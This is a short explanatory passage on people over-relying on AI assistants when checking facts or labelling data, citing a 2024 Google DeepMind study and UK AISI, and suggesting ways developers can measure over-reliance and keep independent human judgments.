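The main danger of assistance is that people stop judging for themselves. In 2024, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. The assistant improved their accuracy overall, but when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much, including when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and evidence it had found led to more appropriate trust. Using the AI's rating when its confidence was high, and the human's rating otherwise, also helped.

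UK AISI also lists the opposite error, where overconfident annotators may ignore good advice. Average accuracy can hide both errors, because an assistant that is right 90% of the time will improve most people's scores even if they copy everything it says. Developers can measure over-reliance by including some cases where the assistant is wrong and counting how often annotators follow it. They can also have annotators record a judgment before seeing any advice, which preserves an independent label in case the assistant shares the model's mistakes.
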